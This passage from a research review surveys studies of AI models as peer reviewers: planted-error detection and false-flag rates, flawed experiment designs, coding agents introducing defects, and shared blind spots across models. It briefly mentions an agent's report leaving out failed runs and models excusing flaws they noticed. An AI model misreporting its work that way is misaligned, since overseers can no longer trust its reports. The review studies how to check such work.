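Newer models find many more errors in papers, at least when the text contains enough information to expose them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 180 errors in 15 recent machine-learning papers. The errors were in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency of the text, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The AI reviewers also received the unaltered papers, and a panel of models and software checks judged whether the problems they flagged there were real.

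| Reviewer | Planted errors detected | Flags on unaltered papers judged false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 81% | 13% (9 of 69) |
| Skepthical | 77% | 4% (4 of 99) |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 64% | 9% (12 of 131) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 11% | 3.5% |

Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with software that checks equations and calculations. The last column gives the share of flags that were false. It is not comparable with Luo and colleagues' figure, which is the share of sound projects that received a flag. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions raised nine false flags on 15 papers, few enough for a person to check. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. On the machine-learning papers, the panel judged 67 per cent of the mathematics flags from the stronger systems to be false.

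Detailed instructions mattered more than access to tools. Claude Code found 34 per cent of the errors when asked only to write a referee report and 73 per cent when given a long checklist. A single call to the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, with the checklist but no tools found 72 per cent. On a second set of papers, in astrophysics, running code raised detection of numerical errors from 79 to 91 per cent. But Claude Code wrote checking scripts only when it had the detailed instructions, and with the short request it just read the paper and replied.

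These rates are little guide to how well reviewers find bugs in code. A reader can find a planted numerical error because it contradicts something else in the paper. But in Li's dashcam campaign, a paper could have described focal loss correctly and consistently while the program used the ordinary loss. Among the researchers whose studies are covered in this section, only Luo and colleagues gave reviewers the code of machine-learning experiments and measured both detection and false alarms.

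### Judging whether a design supports its claim

A reviewer can also look for flaws before an experiment runs. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw, such as tuning one method more than another or using a metric that does not match the claim. Models saw 1,858 pairs, each in both orders, and had to choose the sounder design.

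Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. But a real reviewer usually has only one design, with no flawless version to compare it with. When models scored each design separately, Opus 5 scored the original higher in only 69 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This test has no false-alarm rate because the models never had to declare a design sound or unsound.

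The models' explanations show that they often noticed the flaw and then excused it. Some accepted it as common practice. Others preferred the flawed design because it was more specific, or repeated the design's own justification as evidence in its favour. Models did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind. So a reviewer asked a specific question, such as whether both methods had the same tuning budget, is likely to do better than one asked whether the experiment is sound overall.

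The pairs are harder than a random sample of flaws because Ebadian and colleagues removed those that several models had solved easily. Some answers are also debatable. The team estimates, from a check by people with graduate training in machine learning, that 86 per cent of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw.

### When author and reviewer are the same model

Within each AlphaLab campaign, the same model acts as builder, critic and tester, so an error in interpreting a metric in one role may recur in the others. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from general software. They collected 212 changes to open-source projects that had each introduced a defect, which developers later repaired. On average, eleven models made the requested change successfully 61 per cent of the time, but they did so without introducing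 the defect only 15 per cent of the time.

The models could fix these defects 91 per cent of the time when given a description of the defect. Prompting Claude Opus 5 to anticipate problems raised its rate of avoiding them by 11 percentage points, but adding popular code-review instructions did not help. The test is hard because the original human developers and their reviewers had missed all of these defects.

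A different model may find errors the first one missed. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran eleven model configurations and commercial tools on the papers. The best found 71 of the errors, and together they found 93. Running the same model three times revealed no new errors.

Different models still miss many of the same errors. All eleven systems missed the same seven errors, although the chance of all of them missing any particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500 if they had missed errors independently. Litvak had created each of the seven by deleting information, such as the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. An agent's report that leaves out failed runs has a similar problem, which a reviewer with the logs could find by comparing them with the report. Pooling reviewers also increases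 the number of comments. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

One way to address the worry about shared blind spots is to start the critic with a fresh context, as AlphaLab does. The critic doesn't see the builder's reasoning, so it can't be swayed by it. Ebadian and colleagues found that models repeat a flawed design's own justification, which suggests that this precaution is worthwhile. But a fresh context doesn't give the model new knowledge, and Litvak's repeated runs, which were separate reviews by the same model, added nothing.

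The tester also runs the code, so the result does not depend only on a model's opinion. In the traffic campaign, the tester compared the code's error calculations with answers worked out by hand for small examples. In AlphaLab's evaluation, a forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier had an error of 0.0287, the same as the published figure. This match is good evidence that the data and metric are right, whichever model wrote the code, but it cannot reveal a leak in a later experiment.

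Tests are less useful when they share the code's assumptions. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) analysed 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system with more than 4,000 automatic tests. In one failure, a component looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it somewhere else. The component fell back to running without filtering for five days. The tests kept passing because their example files followed the same wrong layout.

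Wu reports that people noticed about 70 per cent of the silent failures by reading the system's output, while the tests caught almost none. This comparison is partly circular, because Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed for some time. A separate audit of 15 of the incidents found that the system's written rules had prevented none of them, but that 87 per cent could no longer recur unnoticed after Wu added rules for them. Similarly, when a model reviewer finds a real error in an experiment, an agent can write a fixed test for it and run that test on every later experiment with almost no extra work.
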